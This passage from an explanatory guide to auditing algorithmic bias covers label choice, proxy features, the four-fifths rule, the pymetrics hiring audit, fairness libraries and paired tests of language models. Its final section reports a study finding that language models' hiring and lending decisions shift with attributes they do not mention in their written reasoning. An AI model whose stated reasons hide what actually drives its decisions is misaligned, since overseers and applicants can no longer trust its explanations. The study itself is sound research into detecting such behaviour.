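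By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool wasn't rating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the models could still have distinguished men from women in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

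Dastin doesn't say exactly what the label was. The models learned to penalise the word "women's" either because past decisions favoured men or because the models scored candidates on how closely they resembled earlier ones. A shortage of women's CVs would not have been enough, because if Amazon had hired women at the same rate as men, the word would not have predicted who was hired. Deleting words corrects neither problem. Amazon would have needed a label closer to how well people did the job, but managers' reviews, the obvious choice, can be biased too.

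Dastin's account comes from five unnamed people, who said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. The tool also failed because it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

### What the predicted quantity stands for

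Labels can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes quantities that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from quantities that somebody could measure but hasn't, such as detailed health needs. Engineers can pay to have the second kind measured, but for the first they can only compare several imperfect proxies. In either case, they should write down what they want to know next to what the label records, and ask what could make the two differ more for one group than for another.

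*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, showed how much this can matter. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes were expensive, so the health systems wanted to give places to the patients with the greatest needs.

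The algorithm's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrolment in its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors whether the programme would help.

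Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later outcomes, including diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

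When the researchers compared costs instead of health, the difference almost disappeared. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, its label, so a company that tested it only against cost would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a similar point about conventional validity checks, which cost would have passed as a reliable and well-measured quantity.

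The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including constraints from transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

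The researchers simulated a selection without this bias. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among automatically selected patients, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure describes a selection based on people's actual health, which no model knows in advance. The researchers also trained three models of their own that differed only in their labels. For each, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions:

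| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost almost doubled the Black share of the selected patients. Those patients accounted for less of the future spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money. But such programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, so even an insurer had little reason to predict total cost rather than avoidable cost.

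The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used past records, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version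 of the product.

Later researchers have tried to catch the same fault before training a full model. Gulamali and colleagues used data on 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, to estimate how many examples a model needs to learn what the high-risk patients in each group look like. A large difference between two groups suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in each. The estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but didn't differ significantly when it was active chronic conditions. Developers could therefore have used a small sample to choose the better label. However, Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was better, and the method can only rank labels that somebody has recorded.

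*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the health-cost case to examine how the choice of features affects which patients a model identifies when its label is a poor proxy. Adding a feature can worsen the selection if the feature predicts the label but not what the label stands for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* gives the example of a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

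### Which features reveal group membership

Removing a protected characteristic from a model, or fairness through unawareness, achieves little if the other features contain the same information. The proxy test measures how much of it they contain:

1. Take the features the model will receive, without the label and without the protected characteristic.
2. Train a separate model to predict the protected characteristic from them.
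3. Apply this model to people who were not in its training data, and calculate its AUC.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person from the group than to a randomly chosen person from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means the features reveal everyone's group.

Ceccon and colleagues ran this test on their eight combinations. The table shows the results and the gap in false negative rates, in percentage points, before and after they mislabelled some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable cases.

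| Data and characteristic | AUC of the proxy test | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% mislabelled | Gap with all mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
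| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, race | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The AUC shows how easily a model could treat the groups differently if doing so helped it fit the labels. A high AUC doesn't prove that the model will be biased. A patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from the X-rays, yet they have the smallest gap with the original labels. There can also be a large gap when the AUC is low, as with the COMPAS features, where race is fairly hard to predict but the gap is 17 points.

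The last column shows this most clearly. Where the AUC was above 0.9, mislabelling every favourable case in the disadvantaged group added between 27 and 47 points to the gap. In the two datasets with an AUC below 0.7, the change was not statistically significant. A model can learn to mark down one group only if it can recognise the group's members. In the employment data it mostly couldn't, so the wrong labels also made it miss more qualified people in the advantaged group, which increased the total number of errors but spread them more equally between the groups.

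Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold above which a dataset fails, and eight combinations are too few to derive one. A sensible reading is that proxies are a minor concern when the value is near 0.5, and that engineers need to be very sure of their labels when it is above 0.9.

Engineers can find out which features are responsible by running the test on one feature at a time, though several harmless-looking features may reveal a group only in combination. If nobody has recorded the protected characteristic, they can't run the test and have to list features that might reveal it. For *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), researchers collected candidates from the literature, such as insurance type and arrival by ambulance, asked ChatGPT for more, and reviewed each by hand. This left 32 variables that should not directly affect how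 urgently a patient needs care.

One repair is to remove the most revealing feature, run the test again and repeat. Removing one feature greatly reduced the bias by marital status in the income data, but had little effect in the employment data, where the proxies were already weak. Removing features also takes legitimate information away from the model, so if the fault is in the label, it's better to change that, as Obermeyer and colleagues did without removing any features.

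A feature can also be less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, have given systematically different readings for different racial groups. The proxy test isn't designed to find this, so engineers have to compare the readings with a more reliable measurement in each group. They can fix the problem with a better instrument or by correcting the readings.

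### What the objective rewards

As the cutoff example showed, an objective that counts every error equally can favour the larger group. Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, call this "optimisation bias", a technical source of bias in which the objective puts accuracy or performance before fairness.

Engineers can use a short calculation to check whether a model could improve its total on the objective by getting worse for one group. They write down what each kind of error adds to the objective, then work out how much of the total comes from each group.

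Engineers can repair the objective by giving more weight to some errors or by limiting the difference between groups. Dai and colleagues tested the second approach on two standard datasets, with a target difference of about five percentage points, and most of their models came close to it. On data about law students, nearly all the models were about 90% accurate at predicting who would pass the bar exam, but one that met the limit on selection rates was only 73% accurate. Engineers should therefore check how a limit affects the predictions as well as whether the model meets it.

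### When a language model writes the code

Engineers increasingly leave these choices to language models, which can write a whole machine-learning pipeline (the program that prepares data and trains a model on it). *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) examined which features language models choose. It used seven datasets on subjects such as credit, employment and reoffending, with 50 differently worded requests for each. Every request listed the available attributes and let the model choose among them. The lists included sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age, and three absurd ones: ID number, "favorite color" and favourite prime number.

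On average, the pipelines used a given sensitive attribute in 88.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% when the researchers asked for a program made of if-else rules instead. The language models were selective about which attributes they used. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the absurd ones. One reason may be that the researchers prompted the models to use only "useful" attributes, and race or age often helps predict what is in the records.

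This measure counts how often an attribute appears among the features that influence the prediction. It doesn't show that anyone was worse off, and Bui and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model with race among its features makes biased predictions depends on the training data. Including an attribute can be necessary to correct a bias, as in the cutoff example. But the researchers read 90 pipelines from their main experiment, and none used the sensitive attributes for anything except prediction.

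The ten language models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-5 Mini and four that specialise in code: DeepSeek Coder 33B, Qwen3 Coder 30B, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and CodeGemma 7B. Developers now have much stronger models, so the 88% may not apply to the tools they use today. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini on decision functions, not pipelines, so their results don't show whether it does. Their measure is closer to harm, though, because they changed only a protected attribute and called a function biased if the decision changed for more than 10% of people. Bias remained common after they tried four ways of reducing it.

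The wording of the request makes a large difference. A general instruction to avoid biased code left the figure for pipelines between 74% and 99%, depending on the model. When Bui and colleagues named the attributes to avoid, the figure fell to between 3% and 9% in three of the larger models, but only to 76% in CodeGemma 7B. An engineer who knows which attributes to exclude can therefore list them in the request and check the feature list in the code.

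Language models can help with that review. Basha and colleagues gave Gemini snippets of Python code and asked it to identify bias. Gemini found 95.7% of the biased snippets, and 84% of its warnings were correct. But reading the code can only uncover faults that are visible in the code, and a pipeline that predicts medical costs looks the same whether the hospital wants to forecast its budget or find its sickest patients.

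## Measuring outcomes for each group

Engineers can also look for bias by counting the decisions a system makes for each group. They don't need access to the model or its training data. For each person, they need the system's decision, the person's group and, ideally, the correct decision. The system's decisions can come from real use or from running it on past cases.

### Tabulating decisions and errors

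The auditor makes a table with a column for each group and rows for the number of applicants, the selection rate, the false negative rate and the false positive rate. The error rates matter because a biased system can select each group at the same rate, as the employer with the cutoff of 60 did. But a real employer can rarely calculate the error rates, because it doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have done.

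In *Q&A*, an interview with Smith (2026), Sarah Bana of Chapman University advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and see how they fare. This works less well for small groups. The employer in the example rejected 70 people in group B, ten of whom were qualified. If it gave a trial to seven of them at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none was qualified. The employer would need several rounds of hiring to get a reliable figure, so most audits of hiring tools rely on selection rates.

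### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The best-known threshold for selection rates comes from the Code of Federal Regulations, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC and three other American agencies adopted jointly. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages one group. They generally don't regard a ratio above 0.8 as such evidence.

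The rule has exceptions in both directions (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made a group's applicants atypical.

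Auditors commonly check statistical significance with a two-sample z-test. Let s₁ and s₂ be the higher and lower selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p the selection rate of both groups together:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator estimates how much the two rates would typically differ by chance if everyone had the same probability of selection. A z of 2 therefore means the gap is twice that size. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

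Suppose a tool recommends 18 of 30 applicants from one group and 24 of 30 from another. The rates are 60% and 80%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the threshold. But the pooled rate p is 0.7 and z is only about 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two more recommendations in the first group would have raised the ratio to 0.83. With the same rates and 45 people in each group, z would be about 2.1.

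Large numbers cause the opposite problem. If a tool recommends 5,000 of 10,000 people in one group and 5,200 of 10,000 in another, z is 2.8, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.96. The difference is almost certainly real, but few people would call it serious. Auditors therefore test both the size of a gap and whether chance could explain it.

*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) calls the rule intuitive and arithmetically direct, but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates. If a system approves 98% of one group and 80% of another, the impact ratio is 0.82 and the system passes, even though it rejects the second group at ten times the rate of the first (20% versus 2%). The rule works best when selection is fairly rare, so auditors of systems that approve nearly everyone should compare rejection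 rates as well.

An AI tool is often just one stage in hiring, and under the guidelines the agencies look first at the whole process. If that process has no adverse impact on a job's applicants, they usually won't examine the separate stages. An employer could therefore use a biased screening tool and offset its effect at the interviews. This enforcement policy doesn't help the qualified people whom the tool screened out.

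The EEOC intends to withdraw its version of the guidelines. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the official agenda projected a final rule in November, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, the arithmetic is just as useful to an employer that wants to know what its software does.

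### Which cases to count together

Combining jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the jobs are pooled, the tool recommends 55% of each group. In job 2, it recommends Black applicants at less than half the rate of white applicants, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. In job 1, it recommends white applicants at the lower rate. The two disparities cancel out in the total, but each still affects the people who applied for that job.

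Pooling applicants for different jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants to one job and 20% of applicants to another, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the tool recommends 68% of the white applicants and 32% of the Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, although the ratio within each job is 1.

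Each job can have its own table, but the samples may then be too small. When the numbers are unreliable, the guidelines let agencies consider evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Suppose that in each of ten similar jobs, 18 of 30 people from one group are recommended and 24 of 30 from the other. No single job gives a significant result, but together they give a z of about 5.3. Pooling is reasonable here because all ten jobs show the same gap, so an auditor should look at the jobs separately before deciding whether to combine them.

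Testing many jobs creates another difficulty. An auditor who tests 1,000 jobs in which everyone has the same chance should expect about 50 significant differences, since the threshold allows false alarms 5% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the jobs that the auditor flags:

1. Convert each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups had the same chance.
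2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare each one with a limit that rises along the list. In 1,000 tests with a target of 5%, the limit is 0.00005 for the first p-value, 0.0001 for the second and 0.005 for the hundredth.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and flag that job and all those before it.

On average, no more than about one in 20 flagged jobs should then be a false alarm.

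### An audit of 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive independent audit of a hiring tool in use. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

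Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model therefore learns who resembles the existing staff, which is a proxy for who would do the job well. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. The researchers counted the 41.8% of applications that pymetrics doesn't recommend as rejections, because an average position gets 2,404 applications and employers can't read them all.

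Pymetrics had reason to expect good results. Its models receive no names or CVs, and the company says it tries to remove bias from every model before release. A study it paid for inspected seven of the models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The company's own published audits, which pooled data across positions, found no difference large enough to attract scrutiny under American law.

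When Bommasani and colleagues pooled their data, they also found no adverse impact. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They then separately examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. A position showed adverse impact if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
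|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction has the largest effect for Hispanic applicants, removing 40 of the 46 positions, while most of the positions remain for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures for their main results, but point out that regulators might also want the uncorrected ones, since they can investigate a single employer.

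The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications by Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 14.7% and 18.5%. If each group had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

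Grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, but the ratio for the whole occupation was 0.81. Only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten positions or fewer. An employer should therefore ask a vendor for results on the employer's own positions. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different employers.

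It is unclear why the disparities remained after the company's debiasing. Bana told Smith that she had no causal evidence but suspected that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance with balloons that players inflate until they pop, and people who have been poor may treat risk differently. She added that the models learn from each firm's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Another possibility is that the models met a constraint on the people in their training data but failed it on applicants.

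These figures don't prove unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't calculate error rates or tell whether another method would have worked as well with less impact. They also applied an American standard to worldwide data. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none.

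The study also doesn't show whether pymetrics was worse than the alternative, because nobody knows whom these employers would have chosen without it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, nevertheless concludes that such tools increase racial bias. In the nearest comparison, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure is lower than 10.6%, but it measures something different because the invented applicants were equally well qualified.

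### People rejected everywhere

Results broken down by group can't show whether a tool keeps rejecting the same individuals. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because each applicant had the same ID across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether this rate is high, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere if each position kept its own rejection rate but decided independently of the others. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. The observed rate was significantly above the researchers' baseline for every number of applications. The result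 for four applications is more reliable than the result for ten because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% rejected by all ten is about 20 people.

The system's design explains much of the pattern. Pymetrics stores game results and reuses them for 330 days, so a person who plays badly once applies with the same results to every employer that uses Pymetrics during that time. Employers also shared 42 models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

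Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the work, and good independent judges would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers acknowledge that this finding, unlike the one on adverse impact, depends on applicants' quality. They compared their results with the experiment by Kline and his coauthors, where the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his coauthors deliberately made their applicants about equally attractive, which removes the main reason for independent employers to agree.

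A simulation gives better evidence that the rejections weren't simply deserved. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so everyone was acceptable to some employers, though some people had applied only where the models rejected them. When the researchers simulated applications to plausible positions, people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

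### Intersecting groups

A system can select women and men at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, but still disadvantage Black women. Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 80 of 100 white women. The selection rate is 60% for each sex and each race, but the tool recommends Black women half as often as Black men. Pooling groups of people hides this difference, just as pooling jobs can hide differences within each job.

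Analysing the pymetrics data by gender alone would have raised little concern. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. When Bommasani and colleagues split each racial group by gender, 56 positions showed adverse impact against Black women and 71 against Black men. They concluded that the disparities followed race, regardless of gender.

Counting Black women and Black men separately nevertheless increases how many people appear to be affected. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications, and positions with adverse impact against Black men received 35.4% of Black men's. These add up to 59,930 applications, compared with 39,986 when the researchers counted Black applicants as one group.

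Part of the increase may come from the method, because each group's rate is now compared with the highest rate among eight smaller groups instead of four larger ones. The highest of several noisy rates is likely to be high partly by luck.

Combining characteristics also shrinks samples quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 25 in each. It is sensible to choose the combinations of concern before looking at the results, and to collect data for longer where numbers are low.

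### When nobody recorded the group

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data hadn't stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count everyone affected and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That is reasonable for the total, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if the applicants who stated their race did better or worse than those who didn't.

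An auditor can test how much missing race data could affect the result. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and 200 state their race. The tool recommends 50 of the 100 known Black applicants and 70 of the 100 known white applicants, a ratio of 0.71. It also recommends 180 of the 300 applicants who did not state their race. If half of those 300 are Black and half are white, and the tool recommended each group at the same rates as before, the ratio remains 0.71. But if it recommended 105 of those 150 Black applicants and 75 of those 150 white applicants, Black applicants have the higher rate overall, 62% against 58%. The second assumption may be unlikely, but only further information about the people who did not state their race can rule it out.

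The best source of data on race is often a file that somebody already has. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about race, and some have already asked on their own application forms. Linking those forms to pymetrics's records would fill some of the gaps without guesswork. After making its decisions, an employer can also send a confidential survey to a random sample of applicants and concentrate on getting those people to answer.

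When auditors don't have data on race, they can estimate it. The usual method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Suppose, for simplicity, that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant lives in an area with two in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1), or 75%. The audit counts this person as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a white one.

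Such estimates can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for. Suppose 100 applicants have this surname and neighbourhood, 75 Black and 25 white. The tool recommends 30 of the Black applicants, or 40%, and 15 of the white ones, or 60%. The auditor can see only that it recommended 45 of the 100, and because everyone has the same weights, the method assigns a rate of 45% to both groups. The method can detect disparities between people with different surnames and addresses, but not between people who share them. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to work with and didn't estimate race.

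### What toolkits calculate and what they leave open

Free software can do most of this arithmetic. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 libraries. The most popular were AI Fairness 360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, a community project. All 13 measure bias, and seven also include methods for reducing it. Together, the libraries cover selection rates, error rates and precision by group, as well as measures for individuals and for intersecting groups.

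The engineer has to supply the decisions, the correct labels and the groups, and the software accepts whatever it receives. If the labels are biased, so are the error rates. If the file combines two jobs, the software will pool them unless the engineer tells it to separate them.

Even the impact ratio depends on the library. Fairlearn's standard function divides the lowest selection rate by the highest. In AI Fairness 360, the engineer names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the library divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's. For job 1 in the pooling example, Fairlearn would return 0.67. AI Fairness 360 would return 1.5 if the engineer had named white applicants as the privileged group, so someone who checks only for values below 0.8 would miss the disparity.

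People can also easily misuse the result. Das and colleagues reprint code from a public project that takes the impact ratio from AI Fairness 360 and records its distance from 0.5. The ratio is 1 when selection rates are equal, so anyone who read that distance as a measure of bias would consider a ratio of 0.5 unbiased.

Das and colleagues found 204 public projects that actually used one of the libraries, mostly to measure fairness between whole groups rather than between individuals or intersecting groups. They also analysed 4,212 posts from the libraries' discussion pages. Developers reported bugs and installation problems, asked which method to use, and struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own case.

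An engineer should also check whether anyone still maintains a tool. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, but only 32% of them had any code changes in the previous year.

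## Testing language models for bias

The pymetrics audit was possible because the tool makes one kind of decision and keeps a record of each one. A general-purpose language model may screen CVs for one company, answer patients' questions for another and write bedtime stories for a parent, so there is no single kind of decision to tabulate. Its developer also rarely knows which groups its users belong to.

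Engineers can't learn much about bias by checking the training data beforehand, because there is too much text for anyone to read and many companies keep it secret. Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington says of language models in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that she and her colleagues "can only poke at them from the outside".

A model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the text that a user or company gives it. It may treat two groups alike when a question is asked alone, but unequally when the same question comes with a paragraph about an employer. A test with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

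One advantage of testing a language model is that testers can give it the same case thousands of times with one detail changed, and the earlier versions won't affect its later answers.

### Paired inputs and McNemar's test

In a paired-input test, an engineer gives a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the decisions. Kline and his coauthors tested employers on the same principle. A language model can assess the same CV under two different names, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate.

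Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 CVs, gives each a woman's name in one version and a man's name in the other, and asks a model whom to interview. The results are:

| | Model interviews the man | Model rejects the man |
|---|---|---|
| Model interviews the woman | 470 | 60 |
| Model rejects the woman | 30 | 440 |

The model interviews 530 women and 500 men, a gap of 3 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 910 pairs in which both versions got the same decision and uses only the 90 in which the decision flipped. If the name made no difference, each flip would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, so about 45 should go each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

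(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, so chance alone would produce such an uneven split about twice in 1,000 tests.

The z-test for selection rates would have missed this gap, since it gives a z of only 1.3. The test treats the CVs as coming from 2,000 unrelated people, so it has to allow for the possibility that the women happened to be better qualified. Pairing rules that out because the two versions of each CV have the same qualifications. For the same reason, the engineer doesn't need to know who deserved an interview.

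The decision flipped in 9% of pairs, but some decisions would have flipped even if both versions had carried the same name, because many language models give varying answers to the same question. An engineer can measure this noise by submitting each input twice.

As with selection rates, opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out, so engineers should test each job separately.

Paired-input tests check for disparate treatment and can miss disparate impact, as the cutoff program showed, so an employer that uses a language model still has to compare its real decisions across groups.

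### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A paired-input test can detect only the effects of details that somebody thought to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such details, focusing particularly on biases that a model doesn't disclose. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a reviewer who reads it could miss these biases.

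Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the inputs, such as CVs, into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 inputs to a language model and ask which attributes might influence a decision. It doesn't see the answers of the model under test.
3. Have a language model write instructions for adding each attribute to an input and for removing it, then use them to create pairs. Another language model discards attributes whose pairs also differ in other ways.
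4. Run the model under test on the original inputs. Drop any attribute that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, since such a bias isn't hidden.
5. Run the model on pairs made from 20 inputs in each group, and double the number at each later stage.
6. At each stage, read the reasoning for the pairs in which the decision flipped. Drop the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of these answers.
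7. Apply McNemar's test to the remaining attributes, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing many of them. Stop early if the evidence is already strong or an attribute has almost no chance of reaching significance.

Repeating a fact from the CV doesn't count as citing it in this method, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does.

The researchers used 1,336 hiring cases for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the significant gaps in acceptance rates, in percentage points, for attributes that the models rarely or never cited.

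| | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2.8 to 5.1 in favour of women, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1 in favour of Black-sounding names, in five models | 4.0 in favour of Spanish speakers, in QwQ-32B |
| Lending | 1.5 to 2.8 in favour of women, in five models | 2.0 to 6.0 in favour of minorities, in two models | 2.1 to 4.8 in favour of proficient English, in three models; 3.3 to 4.4 in favour of a formal tone, in two; 3.7 in favour of minority religions, in Claude Sonnet 4 |
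| Admissions | 2.6 to 6.0 in favour of women, in three models | 2.6 to 5.8 in favour of minorities, in four models | None |

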